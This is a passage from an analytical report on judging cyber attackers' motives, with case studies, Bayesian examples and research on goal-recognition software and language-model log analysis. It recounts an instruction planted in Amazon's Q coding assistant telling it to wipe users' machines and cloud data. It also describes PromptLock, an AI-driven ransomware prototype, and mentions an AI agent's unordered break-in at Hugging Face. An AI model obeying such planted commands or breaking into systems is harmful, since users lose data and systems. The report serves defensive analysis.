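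The evidence has halved the probability of extortion, but three explanations are now equally likely. An analyst who had to pick one of them would be wrong about 71% of the time.

The sabotage explanation shows how much the priors matter. It fits the evidence best and has the least evidence against it, so an analyst who followed Heuer's rule would probably prefer it. Bayes' rule ranks it last because preparation for sabotage was so rare to begin with. With equal priors, both methods would rank sabotage first.

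A small change in one estimate would also break the tie. If the analyst thought extortionists were a little more patient and gave them a likelihood of 0.2, extortion would rise to 45% and espionage and testing would fall to 23% each. Analysts could reasonably disagree about this estimate, since UNC6040's victims received extortion notes long after the thefts.

A single discovery could make one motive much more likely than the others. Suppose the intruder had opened the company's cyber-insurance policy, which an extortionist could use to decide how much to demand. If the chance of opening it were 50% for an extortionist, 5% for a spy or a tester and 2% for a saboteur, the probability of extortion would rise from 29% to 82%. This calculation assumes that opening the policy is independent of the earlier evidence.

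If the company had instead locked the account ten minutes after the first login, hardly any intruder would have had time to copy data or send a ransom note. Finding neither would then be almost equally likely under all four explanations. With likelihoods of 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.85, in the order of the table, the posteriors would be 60%, 20%, 5% and 14%, almost exactly the same as the priors.

An attack that stops early leaves almost no evidence of motive. The analyst can still estimate a 60% probability that the motive was extortion, but that figure comes from priors based on other attacks. If those priors came from a vendor's caseload, the estimate would also reflect the gaps in that caseload.

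### Saying how likely and how sure

Analysts usually report these judgements in words. US intelligence agencies use a scale that defines "very unlikely" as 5 to 20%, "unlikely" as 20 to 45%, "roughly even chance" as 45 to 55%, "likely" as 55 to 80% and "very likely" as 80 to 95%. Without a scale, readers supply their own numbers. Karvetski and Mandel cite research in which people took "likely" to mean 69% on average and "very likely" to mean 82%.

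Even when analysts use a scale, a correct sentence can mislead. In the four-way example, extortion, espionage and testing are each "unlikely" at 29%. A manager who reads only that espionage is unlikely may stop worrying about it, even though no other explanation is more likely. This is why Heuer, in his seventh step, asks analysts to report on all the explanations.

Confidence is separate from likelihood. It describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, and analysts usually rate it high, moderate or low. In the ten-minute case, extortion is "likely" at 60%. Confidence in that estimate should be low because it comes almost entirely from the prior. Under US standards, analysts should not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

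Confidence can also vary within one case. An analyst may be sure which machines an intruder used but unsure of the motive. The Diamond Model can show that difference because it has a separate confidence value for each feature. The STIX standard has one score from 0 to 100 for a whole record, so the score for an attacker's profile covers the aliases and the motive together.

### Tests of Heuer's method

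Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls his method of that name (ACH) "a surprisingly effective, proven process". Structured techniques like it became compulsory in US intelligence after a 2004 law, which followed the failures to prevent the September 11 attacks and to judge Iraq's weapons correctly. But there was little evidence that these techniques worked. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reviews an early experiment with only 24 participants, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among those with experience.

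Mandel and colleagues ran a more direct test with fifty British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. They randomly assigned half to take ACH training and use the method on a test problem. The other half worked on the problem however they liked and took the training afterwards.

The problem concerned a captured man from one of four fictional tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The analysts received twelve facts about him, such as his language and whether he had a job, and were told how common each was in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives the correct answer if the facts are independent. The man most probably belonged to the second-largest tribe (46%, against 31% for the largest).

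The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the other group's by 21. Random guesses would have been off by 33. The gap was small enough to be chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that ACH did harm, but it found no improvement. Both groups' probabilities were also too high overall. The four should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

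Analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which facts were useful. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the true values, compared with 0.17 for the other analysts. However, this did not improve their probability estimates.

Dhami and colleagues looked for the reason in the same fifty analysts' written notes. Only three of the 25 analysts trained in ACH used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the 25 in the other group. The sizes gave the prior probabilities, which Heuer's table has no column for. Most of the trained analysts also ignored Heuer's central rule, which is to count only the evidence against each explanation. Five followed it, while 19 also counted the evidence in favor. Nine of the 25 trained analysts picked the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 in the other group whose answers the researchers could score.

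The study therefore tested ACH as people use it after half a day's training. Analysts who followed every step might have done better or worse. The problem was also artificial, because investigators never know exactly how common a clue is among spies and extortionists.

Karvetski and Mandel tried to make the evidence more realistic. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, who were not intelligence analysts, to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check and two informants with Admiralty grades. In one case, the check found that the suspect was "likely" a street artist. An F3 informant agreed, but an A1 informant said he belonged to a gang.

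Before seeing the cases, the participants said what probabilities they attached to these words and grades. If someone took them to mean 75%, 55% and 95%, Bayes' rule would give an 84% chance that the suspect was a gang member. The researchers could then check whether each participant's answers were consistent with the probabilities they had stated. Using ACH did not make the answers more consistent. With or without it, participants revised their judgements too little in response to the evidence, and those using ACH also tended to score evidence that favoured neither side as if it favoured one.

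The newest experiment tested a different bias, the tendency to favour whoever is paying. Threat analysts may have this bias too, since a client might prefer to hear that a foreign state, rather than a teenager, got into its network. Otzipka and Volbert gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case and asked them to act as expert witnesses. They told each participant that the defence, a lawyer supporting the prosecution, or the court had hired them. Participants hired by the defence emphasised evidence that undermined the child's statement more than those hired by the prosecution side did. Using ACH didn't significantly change this difference or how credible participants found the statement.

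The participants who didn't use ACH followed the standard German procedure, which already requires experts to test alternative explanations, so ACH was being compared with a strong method. It might still help people who would otherwise consider only one explanation. None of the three experiments involved a computer intrusion or asked about an attacker's motive, but they tested how well people weigh several explanations against mixed evidence, which is the skill analysts need for motive.

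*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published in the CIA's own journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, also criticizes Heuer's approach. It argues that Heuer attributes analysts' mistakes to emotion and psychological bias and leaves out errors of logic. The totals of 154% and 177% are errors of logic, and none of Heuer's eight steps would reveal them.

Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% would become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This alone reduced the average error by 35%. Averaging the corrected answers of all fifty analysts brought the reduction to 61%, but much of the gain from averaging came from evening out extreme answers, and averaging improved random guesses by a similar amount. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first two or three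 people, so even a small security team could try it.

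## Cases in which the apparent motive was wrong or hidden

Investigators of real attacks seldom have a known answer to check their conclusions against, as experimenters do. In a few well-documented cases, however, later evidence overturned the first interpretation of the motive, or at least cast doubt on it.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, locked their computers and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. It looked like Petya, a ransomware program from 2016, so the attackers appeared to be criminals who wanted money.

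Security researchers began to doubt within a day that the 2017 Petya attack was meant to collect ransoms. Suiche (2017), in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware*, compared its code with the 2016 version. The 2016 program saved the parts of the disk it changed so that its operators could restore them. The 2017 program overwrote 18 blocks of the disk without saving them. Suiche concluded that it was a wiper, malware that permanently destroys data, and that the ransom demand was meant to mislead the media.

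Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* added stronger evidence. In earlier versions of Petya, the "installation ID" on the victim's screen contained the information the attackers needed to work out the key to the disk. In NotPetya it was a string of random characters, so the attackers couldn't unlock the disk even if the victim paid and sent the ID.

NotPetya's behavior did not establish its developers' intent, because they might have made a mistake. A Kaspersky researcher quoted by Threatpost called the outbreak a wiper attack but left it to others to say whether that was intentional. F-Secure's *NotPetya is Full of Bugs and Questions* called the malware "almost fully functional ransomware" that someone had released in a hurry.

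The argument that NotPetya was a botched extortion attempt was stronger than it may seem now. The malware encrypted a victim's files one by one, then restarted the computer and encrypted the master file table, the disk's index of file locations. The random ID ruled out recovery only for the master file table. F-Secure found that the encryption of individual files was reversible if the victim could get the right key from the malware's author. A commenter on the blog Errata Security (2017) added that the blocks Suiche had found overwritten normally contain almost nothing of value, and asked why someone who only wanted to cause damage would build half of a working decryption system.

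A week after the NotPetya attack, people claiming to be the hackers offered a key to all the files for 100 bitcoins, then worth about $250,000. Motherboard sent them an encrypted Word document as a test, and they returned it decrypted about two hours later. They signed their announcement with NotPetya's private key, so they were almost certainly connected to the attack. Suiche thought they were trolling, and pointed out that they needed a code from a text file on the victim's computer, which the victim might be unable to reach once the malware had locked the disk.

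The strongest evidence of the intent behind NotPetya came from how the malware reached its victims. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. It alleges that they tampered with updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies used to send tax information to the government. From April 2017, the altered updates collected the official ID numbers of the organisations that installed them. The officers allegedly released the malware on the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day and celebrated afterwards.

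An extortionist might collect ID numbers to find out which victims could pay the most, but that motive is unlikely here because the attackers asked every victim for $300. The indictment calls the ransom demand "a ruse". It also states that the attackers could not have recovered victims' files, a claim that is too broad given Motherboard's test.

Researchers showed within a day or two that paying the NotPetya ransom would not recover the disk. The British government took almost eight months to publicly blame the Russian military, and Russia "categorically" denied the accusation, according to The Washington Times (2018). The US brought charges more than three years after the attack, and no court has tested them. Meanwhile, insurers and their customers disputed whether the attack was an act of war.

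### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware knocked out the Games' website and wifi, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer and soon had too many suspects for the list to be useful.

Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, examined the clues to who was behind the malware. One file name and an unusual way of wiping large files resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean state group. About 18.5% of the code matched a tool used by a Chinese group, APT3, but that tool came from Mimikatz, a password-stealing program that anyone can download. A function for generating encryption keys had previously appeared only in the malware of another Chinese group, APT10. The malware also spread in a similar way to NotPetya. Talos judged the evidence contradictory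 and declined to name anyone.

On 13 February, Kaspersky found what looked like the decisive clue. The Rich header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper exactly matched one from Lazarus, and matched no other file that Kaspersky had. A Rich header is a hidden block of data that Microsoft's programming tools write into the programs they build. It lists the tools the programmer used, so it is something like a fingerprint of the programmer's computer.

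The researchers doubted the match with Lazarus, a North Korean group, partly because the motive made no sense. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* pointed out that Kim Jong-un's sister attended the Olympic opening ceremony. The passwords didn't fit either, since Lazarus protected its programs with passwords of more than 30 characters and this attacker had used "123".

Kaspersky's researchers compared the header with the program itself. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when those tools came out, and its start-up code was a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file. Kaspersky also found a second version of the wiper, apparently built in a rush just before the ceremony, that still had its real header.

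Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) suggested a false flag, meaning that evidence had been planted to incriminate someone else. Kaspersky published proof of the false flag on 8 March, within a month of the attack. Anyone with a copy of the malware could check the proof, which mattered because Kaspersky is a Russian company and Russia was by then a suspect.

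The forgery was evidence that the attackers wanted people to blame North Korea, but it didn't explain why they had attacked the Olympics. Kaspersky suggested that they might have been showing off their abilities in some secret negotiation, testing a weapon, or practising false flags. In late February anonymous US officials blamed Russian military spies, and analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* thought the motive might be revenge for the International Olympic Committee's doping ban on Russia's team. Schneier (2018), in *Russians Hacked the Olympics*, doubted this. He thought that if the Russians had tried to blame North Korea, they were more likely trying to disrupt relations between the two Koreas and the United States, but said he didn't know.

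US prosecutors later alleged in an indictment that the same Russian military unit attacked the Games in revenge for the ban of 5 December 2017. But the indictment also dates the first preparations for hacking Olympic organisations to early November, a month before the ban. The ban itself is therefore a poor explanation for why the operation began. Revenge could still have been the motive, since the doping dispute had been going on for years and had already kept 111 Russian athletes out of the 2016 Summer Games.

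Kaspersky and Schneier both reasoned from motive. This helped Kaspersky because it led to a technical test that showed the header was forged. Schneier had no comparable test because the US evidence was classified.

### Volt Typhoon

Unlike NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer, the intrusions that the US government attributes to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, caused almost no obvious damage. The group got into the networks of American energy, transport and water organisations, and in some cases stayed for at least five years. A small water company that found such an intruder, with nothing broken and little worth stealing, might reasonably have thought that a thief had given up.

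Rafati's *Volt Typhoon* recounts that Microsoft first described the group publicly in May 2023. At the time, Microsoft had moderate confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In February 2024, US agencies said in a joint advisory, quoted by The Record, that they had "high confidence" that the group was positioning itself to reach and disrupt operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches.

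The agencies reasoned that neither the group's choice of victims nor its behaviour fit ordinary espionage. Some victims were small organisations that would have little to interest a spy, and the group kept its access for years and moved towards the control systems. The agencies could also see many victims at once, and a long list of quiet break-ins across several utilities is hard to explain as failed theft.

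A spy might also break into small organisations because they are easy to enter and make good cover for attacks on larger ones. Some of the victims were on Guam, a US territory with large military bases, so even a local utility's records could have military value. OODA Loop's *US Says China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Pre-Positioning for Cyberattacks Against Critical Infrastructure* (2024) noted that the group's known activity still amounted to espionage, but it also quoted John Hultquist of Mandiant, who took the group's interest in control systems as a sign that it meant to cause major shutdowns.

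China denied responsibility, and in April 2024 its foreign ministry said that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang with no state backing. That claim is hard to reconcile with the intruders staying for five years without asking for money.

In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The remarks were indirect, but most of the US delegation took them as an admission and a warning. They are the closest China has come to stating a motive, and they fit the American reading. But the account is second-hand, and a government that wants to deter the United States from defending Taiwan has a reason to let it believe that its power and water are at risk. The remarks are consistent both with a plan to cause blackouts in a war and with an effort mainly to make the United States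 worry about them.

The agencies' conclusion is probably right but difficult to test. The TSA (2024), the US transport security agency, described the suspected plan as one for "a major crisis or conflict", so the absence of an attack before such an event is not evidence against the plan.

### PromptLock

On 25 August 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025), the Slovak security company ESET found a program that used an AI model to write its own attack scripts. ESET found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The program sent fixed instructions to gpt-oss:20b, a freely available OpenAI model, which returned scripts that searched a computer's files, copied them out and encrypted them. ESET named the program PromptLock and, two days after finding it, announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware.

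Researchers at New York University wrote a program to show that a language model could carry out a whole ransomware attack, and uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing. ESET found it there without knowing where it came from, which led to the belief that it was criminal malware, as Infosecurity Magazine explained in an update to its story. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, the program doesn't work outside a laboratory.

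The researchers settled the matter by contacting ESET. The university's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* dates the contact to two days after the announcement, but ESET dated its correction 3 September, a week after the announcement.

ESET had been more careful than many of the headlines. Its announcement of 27 August 2025 already called PromptLock a proof of concept, and ESET had also noticed that a function for destroying data seemed to be unfinished. In its correction, ESET maintained that its findings were still valid and that PromptLock was the first known AI-powered ransomware, which is fair as a description of the code.

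"Proof of concept" describes how finished a program is, and criminals write prototypes too, so the label doesn't reveal why a program was written. The clue to the author's purpose was that nobody had reported being attacked. A file on VirusTotal may come from a victim, a criminal checking whether antivirus software will detect it, or a researcher. Kaspersky had faced a milder form of this problem with Olympic Destroyer, because some of the copies on VirusTotal contained passwords from researchers' own test machines. An analyst who mistook those machines for victims would have been wrong about which computers were attacked.

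### Amazon's Q coding assistant

In July 2025 someone added an instruction to Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers, telling it to wipe the user's computer and delete their data from Amazon's cloud. The intruder later told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's AI "security theater" (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*).

SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) relates the intruder's account of the tampering. The intruder said it began on 13 July with a proposed change to the assistant's public code, and that Amazon's systems then gave them administrator credentials "on a silver platter". Amazon released the altered version, 1.84.0, on 17 July. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times across all versions.

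JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) found that the planted code started Amazon's AI tool and passed it a request for commands that would wipe the machine and its cloud resources. This looked like sabotage, but the intruder said the wiper was deliberately defective and meant as a warning, to see whether Amazon would own up.

Amazon's own account supports part of this. Its cloud division, AWS (2025), found that the code had gone out with the extension but failed to run because of a syntax error. A deliberately harmless wiper might fail this way, but so might a real one that its author hadn't tested.

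Suppose an investigator starts with even odds between a harmless warning and a real attempt at destruction, before considering the broken code or the intruder's explanation. The code would certainly fail if it was a warning, and might fail by accident 20% of the time if it was not, so the failure multiplies the odds of a warning by five. Someone who had planted a warning would probably explain it, say 90% of the time. A saboteur whose code had failed might tell the same story to seem less guilty, say 45% of the time, so the explanation only doubles the odds. Together, the failure and the explanation raise the probability of a warning from 50% to about 91%, but most of the increase comes from the failure. If untested code of this kind failed by accident half the time, the probability would be 80%.

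These numbers are invented, but the statement would be weak evidence on most reasonable estimates, because the intruder made it afterwards and stood to benefit from it. A message written before the release, telling a friend that the code would not run, would be much stronger evidence, because a saboteur would have had little reason to write one.

The statement also combines a claim about motive, that the attacker wanted to embarrass Amazon, with a claim about intent, that the attacker wanted the code to fail. The first could be true and the second false, since wiping a few thousand computers would have embarrassed Amazon much more.

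The intruder's complaint about Amazon had some substance. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* reported that Amazon seemed to have removed the instruction on 18 July, five days before 404 Media published the story. AWS's first bulletin, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), referred only to an "attempted" code change. McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, wrote that if the intruder had meant to test whether Amazon would own up, Amazon had failed. But a saboteur could have made the same complaint, so its accuracy is little help in judging the intruder's intent.

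### Comparing the errors

| Case | First or obvious reading | What changed it | How long it took | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Extortion | A random ID that made payment useless | A day or two | Trusting form over function |
| Olympic Destroyer | A North Korean or Chinese attack | A header that didn't match the program | 27 days | Trusting planted evidence |
| Volt Typhoon | Spying, or a break-in that came to nothing | Many victims with little worth stealing | Nine months from first disclosure to high confidence | Reading a missing payoff as a failed crime |
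| PromptLock | Criminal ransomware | The authors came forward | About a week | Assuming that harmful code has a criminal author |
| Amazon Q | Sabotage | The intruder's statement and a syntax error | Ten days, and still unsettled | Possibly taking a stated motive at face value |

Judging malware by how it looks rather than what it does is the easiest of these errors to catch, because an analyst with a copy can check whether paying the ransom would recover the data. Detecting planted evidence takes more skill, and sometimes luck. Kaspersky had to know what a genuine header should contain, and was lucky that the attackers forgot to forge the second one.

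When an attack has no visible payoff, a single victim can do little to explain it, since the evidence that explained Volt Typhoon was spread across other organisations' networks. F-Secure also misread a missing payoff in NotPetya. Its analysts saw ransomware that could not collect a ransom properly and suspected a bungled crime, but the failure to collect was probably deliberate. They were right that the malware had bugs, and within weeks of the attack they were taking the possibility of a state attack more seriously.

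Analysts can also overcorrect. After NotPetya, they may mistake ransomware for a disguised wiper when its broken decryption is only a programming error. After Olympic Destroyer, they may dismiss any inconvenient clue as a false flag. Kaspersky avoided this by showing that the header was false before drawing conclusions from that. An analyst who can't find a similar mismatch should give the clue less weight, but not treat it as proof that someone else carried out the attack.

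The PromptLock mistake did the least harm, causing a few days of alarm before it was corrected. The assumption behind it, that a criminal was responsible, may do more harm as AI agents become common, since no criminal ordered the break-in at Hugging Face either.

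## Software that predicts an attacker's goal

Experts needed a day or two to realize that NotPetya's ransom demand was fake, and months to reach high confidence about Volt Typhoon's goal. Defenders want an answer during the attack, so researchers have tried to automate the inference. Some programs calculate which goal best explains an intruder's steps, while others use a language model to interpret the logs. The predicted goal is usually a machine, a file or a type of attack, which is closer to intent than to motive.

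### Ranking goals by the cheapest route

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) defines plan recognition as identifying an agent's possible goals and plans from its observed actions. Many methods use a plan library, a list of goals with the steps that lead to each. For example, a security team might write down the usual steps of a ransomware attack and of a data theft. The program would then look for plans that contain the steps in the logs, but it couldn't recognise a plan that isn't in the library.

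An attack graph avoids some of this work. It maps the machines and weaknesses in a network and the moves an intruder could make between them, so a program can calculate the routes itself. A method from 2010 can then rank the goals. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, used ordinary planning software, which finds the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches a goal. For each goal G, the planner works out the cost of the cheapest route that includes the observed actions O, and of the cheapest route that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood is:

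P(O | G) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(βΔ))

The likelihood of the observed actions under goal G gets closer to 1 the more extra effort an intruder with that goal would need to avoid them. The positive number β sets the strength of intruders' assumed preference for easier routes. The program then uses Bayes' rule to combine the likelihoods with the prior probability of each goal.

Suppose an intruder wants either to encrypt a company's files for ransom or to steal its product designs. In both plans, the intruder first logs in with a stolen password, gets administrator rights and reaches the file server. An extortionist would then delete the backups and encrypt the files, while a spy would compress the designs and send them out. Each plan has five steps with a weight of 1 each, and any route that avoids the shared steps has a total weight of 7.

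After the three shared steps, Δ is 5 − 7 = −2 for both goals. With β set to 1, both likelihoods are 88%, so two goals that started at 50% each stay there. If extortion had started at 75%, it would still be at 75%. No formula can separate the two goals from these steps alone, because an attacker would take them for either goal.

If the intruder then deletes the backups, Δ stays at −2 for extortion. For theft it rises to 6 − 5 = 1, because deleting backups is a wasted step for an intruder who wants to steal data, and the likelihood falls to 27%. With equal priors, extortion is now 77% likely. If β were 3, extortion would be 95% likely given the same log entries, so the apparent certainty depends partly on how efficient intruders are assumed to be.

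The program also ranks only the goals on its list. A saboteur, like an extortionist, might delete the backups and encrypt the files, so a program whose list included only extortion and theft would probably have classified NotPetya as extortion.

One of Ramírez and Geffner's tests was an intrusion-detection problem with 15 possible goals. When the program saw a tenth of the intruder's actions, an average of 1.8 goals tied for first place, and the true goal was always among them. When it saw half the actions, only the true goal ranked first. But the researchers had generated the actions from optimal plans, so every simulated intruder was perfectly efficient. The sample could also include actions from late in the plan, which a defender in the middle of an attack would not yet have seen.

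A more recent paper, *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (2026), tries to infer likely targets from limited observations by combining the cost of each move with the strategic value of each asset. It treats an attacker's goal as a target asset or security objective, so it aims to predict intent but not motive. The asset values could also cause errors. Some of Volt Typhoon's victims had little worth stealing, and a program that gave their systems a low value would have ranked them as unlikely targets.

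### Working backwards to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function, a score for each action in each situation, that would make the observed behaviour close to the best possible. It doesn't need a list of goals. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shinde and Doshi, 2025) applied the method to six attacks by red teams, people who attack systems with the owner's permission. The teams carried out the attacks for a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

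The software linked log entries into a graph of programs, files and network connections. It then matched parts of the graph to templates for actions such as gaining higher privileges or downloading a tool. In one attack, the matching reduced a graph of 44,974 items to 55 actions.

The reward for taking action a in situation s is a weighted sum of six features:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w₆φ₆(s, a)

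Each φ is 1 if the feature applies and 0 if it doesn't, and the software estimates the weights w. The features are discoverability, attributability, sophistication, impact, evasion and duration. For a sequence of observed actions X, the probability of a reward function is proportional to:

P(R) × the product over all steps of [e^(βQ(s, a)) ÷ the sum of e^(βQ(s, b)) over every available action b]

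Q is the total reward an attacker could expect from taking an action and then acting as well as possible. A reward function therefore scores well if the attacker usually chose one of the best available actions.

The method has the same difficulty with the intruder on the file server. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 10 and each step costs 1. The three shared steps are equally valuable under the extortionist's reward and the spy's, so the probability of each goal stays at 50%. On the file server, deleting the backups has a Q of 8 for the extortionist, who needs two steps to finish, and 7 for the spy, who needs three. Compressing the designs has a Q of 7 for the extortionist and 8 for the spy. If those are the only two actions available and β is 1, deleting the backups raises the probability of extortion to 73%.

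Even a perfect estimate of the reward for stealing the designs would not show whether the thief planned to sell them or give them to a government. Shinde and Doshi's features are even less informative about motive, because they describe an attacker's style. All six attacks received a high weight for attributability, which the researchers define as a preference for actions that help to identify the attacker. But the action they count as attributable is contacting the attacker's control server. Attackers presumably do that to control the machine, and would rather not be identified.

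The inferred preferences were broadly consistent with what Shinde and Doshi call the ground truth. But they had derived that ground truth from the steps of each attack, so the match shows that the preferences summarise what the red teams did and isn't evidence of what the teams wanted. Shinde and Doshi also compared two versions of inverse reinforcement learning, whose feature rankings had correlations of 0.77 to 0.94. Both versions used the same actions and features, so they could agree and both be wrong.

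### Attackers who don't take the efficient route

Both methods assume that an attacker's actions are a reasonably efficient way to get what the attacker wants, which may not be true of an incompetent attacker. In one of the DARPA attacks, the intruder failed to gain higher privileges or to erase a downloaded file. The software gave negative weights to impact and evasion, and Shinde and Doshi counted this as a correct inference, although an intruder who fails to cover their tracks may have wanted very much to do so.

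An analyst can allow for a clumsy attacker by lowering β, but every action then becomes weaker evidence of the goal. With β set to 0.1, deleting the backups would raise the estimated probability that the goal is extortion only from 50% to 54%.

Ramírez and Geffner give an example of how an indirect route can mislead the program. An agent crosses a grid towards one of six goals, A to F, without taking the shortest path. For the first three steps, the program ranks A, B and C highest. After step 7, it ranks C and D highest. It ranks E, the agent's actual goal, highest only after step 11.

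Some intruders, such as those only testing stolen credentials, may have no particular goal yet. Software limited to two categories, extortion and theft, will still assign each a probability for these intruders.

Deception is harder to handle because the attacker is trying to exploit the observer's assumptions. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) defines a step as deceptive if it leaves the real goal no more probable than some other goal. Every path has a last deceptive point, and trying to deceive is no longer worthwhile close to the goal. In the file-server example, an efficient intruder reaches that point after the three shared steps without trying to mislead. A spy willing to waste one step could delete the backups and make the program 77% confident that the goal is extortion.

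Lisý, Píbil and colleagues argue in *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition* that researchers should model this situation as a game in which the observed agent tries to avoid detection. Most research has instead covered cases where being watched doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2025) call this keyhole recognition in *Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications*.

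In Bernardini and colleagues' own game, the defender has to choose one target to protect, and the chance of protecting it in time falls as the attacker gets closer. Suppose a defender who acts after the three shared steps has a 50% chance of choosing correctly and a 90% chance of being in time, and so a 45% chance of succeeding. Waiting for the fourth step raises the chance of choosing correctly to 77%. But if waiting also cuts the chance of being in time to 50%, the chance of succeeding falls to 38%, so the defender should act before the fourth step, even though the guess is less reliable.

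The researchers' strategy did better than less flexible ones in their experiments. But they assume that the attacker chose a target at the start and won't change it, that the defender can follow every move, and that both sides know how likely each target is. Few investigators know whether any of these assumptions is true.

### Language models as log readers

Language models can infer an attacker's goal without a list of goals or a reward formula. They can interpret logs in many formats and explain their conclusions in ordinary language. Several recent systems have used them to reconstruct attacks, with good results.

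*An Automated Attack Investigation Approach Leveraging Threat-Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tests a system on 15 attack scenarios with more than 4.3 million log events. The system found an average of 97.1% of the malicious items and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the harmless ones. ATLAS, an earlier machine-learning system, found 79.2% and wrongly flagged 29.1%.

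*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches logs for relevant entries and gives them to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek V3, the system found everything the researchers asked for in four malware cases: the infected machine's address and name, its user's account, the suspicious websites and the attacker's servers. The researchers didn't ask what the attacker wanted, and Dai and colleagues' scores don't cover that either.

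Models make more mistakes when they have to decide whether activity is malicious at all. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on logs from 51 scenarios, some harmless and some containing attacks. The researchers created 25 of the scenarios and took the other 26 from a public DARPA dataset. They compared the models with one another but not with human analysts.

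On the DARPA data, all five models recognised all five attacks in the basic test of whether an alert was real. But GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also flagged 8% of 145 harmless log segments, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 80%. The models were worse at spotting an intruder moving from one machine to another. The best found 7 of 19 instances.

Nineteen false alarms were each raised by at least four of the five models. In 18 of them, the models' explanations relied heavily on suspicious-looking names. One harmless scheduled task was called "clear_logs", and Gemini 2.5 Pro described its execution as "the most damning evidence". An attacker might delete logs to hide an intrusion, but an administrator might do it to free disk space. The models had in effect inferred intent from a name, and a real attacker can choose an innocent one. The benchmark included no attacks designed to fool language models.

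Comparing several models would remove many of the other errors, since 350 false alarms came from only one or two of them. More specific instructions also helped, raising GPT-5 mini's F1 score for finding data theft from 0.12 to 0.62. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The benchmark measured whether models could recognise malicious activity and particular techniques, but did not test for intent.

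All five models date from 2025. *HIDBench* (2026), which measured only detection, tested the newer Claude Opus 4.6 on three other DARPA datasets, and the results varied widely. On one dataset, all the model's alarms were correct and it missed very little. On another, 86% of its alarms were correct, but its classifications had a correlation of only 0.28 with the true labels, which implies that it missed most of the malicious activity.

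An investigator also needs to know when there isn't enough evidence to support a conclusion. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on this with 216 log extracts, all from known attacks. The models had to classify each extract as showing preparation, execution or results, or as not containing enough evidence to tell. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 44% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Two human reviewers, who had fuller evidence, initially agreed on 92% of the labels.

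When there wasn't enough evidence, every model still named an attack stage at least half the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 93% of the time. The benchmark covers an attack's progress, not its purpose, but answering without enough evidence would also be a serious problem when inferring motive, because evidence of motive is normally thin.

### Group names, false flags and personality

*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions closer to those that threat analysts ask. The researchers combined four existing benchmarks with real threat reports and tested eight general-purpose models and seven specialised in security. GPT-5 was the most accurate at linking an incident to a known group (89%) and to a known campaign (71%). The paper gives no human scores on these tasks.

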